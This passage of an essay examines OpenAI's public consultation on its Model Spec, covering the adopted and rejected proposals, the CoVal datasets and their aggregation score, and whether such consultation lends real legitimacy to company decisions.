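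OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but reading every response by hand won't work for much larger surveys.

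Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the consultation, one adopted change allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic, politician or party. The revised rule still forbids exploiting the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them.

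LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted more tailored political content, which the company rejected because it could enable large-scale political targeting of individuals. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work.

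A survey of individual preferences can give the wrong answer about a shared rule, as the political case shows. A participant who looks at one tailored message may see a useful service. The harm appears when a campaign sends millions of them, and it affects people who never asked for one. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged responses in isolation, without weighing such effects. Letting users personalise a model would not solve this, because one user's choice can still affect everyone else.

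### Turning disagreement into one score

A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), describes how a company turned the participants' criteria into two public datasets. The full version keeps around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that conflict with each other. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt.

One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Participants favoured criteria that told the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but they also favoured one that told it to include relevant Islamic context. The core version leaves out both, so anyone who read only that version would not know that people disagreed about religion. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

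The full version doesn't escape the problem once someone calculates a score. Participants rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and a criterion that a response satisfies contributes

average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

before the researchers scale the total. The fourth root gives extra raters a diminishing influence. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 also contributes 10, since nobody else saw it. This gives unusual goals a surprisingly strong voice. But if eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, it contributes zero, the same as a criterion that everyone considers irrelevant. The score can't distinguish a bitter dispute from indifference.

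Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 prompts with 982 people, 297 of them new to the study. When two responses had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about 75% of comparisons. They predicted the crowd's ranking almost equally well with or without the conflicting criteria.

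This is decent evidence that a simple aggregation rule can predict what a crowd prefers overall, but much weaker evidence that the rule treats people fairly. A rule can predict a combined ranking very well while ignoring a small group. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim to have found the best rule, and they released the data partly so that others could try different ones.

### Can consultation legitimise decisions already made?

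Critics of consultation worry that an organisation can ask the public for suggestions, adopt the ones it likes, and present its own choices as the public's. Some features of OpenAI's process invite this criticism. The company chose the prompts and built them around principles already in the Model Spec, so participants could say how a model should answer a political question but not, for example, whether it should answer such questions for a profit. OpenAI made the final decisions, and it says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy of instructions. LLMBase concludes that providers still largely determine a model's fundamental values.

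OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of how people use AI and shape its behaviour. That seems too strong for a survey whose results the company can choose not to adopt. Participants would have control only if they could make some decision over the company's objection.

There are good replies to parts of this criticism. The consultation did change a rule, and OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can check its interpretation or propose another. OpenAI also acknowledged that an update process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy, and that it hadn't checked its final proposals with participants. A binding vote would not clearly be more legitimate, because nobody elected these 1,000 people, the English requirement excluded most of the world, and they could have voted to allow the tailored political content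 that might harm people outside the survey.

A consultation can be useful without being democratic, if the organisation is honest about how much say it is offering. A hospital that asks patients about schedules A, B and C should tell them beforehand whether their answers will decide the schedule or only inform the managers. It should also let them propose a fourth schedule, explain any refusal, and show them the final version before it takes effect. If the managers can't name an answer that would change their plan, they have already decided and should tell the patients so.
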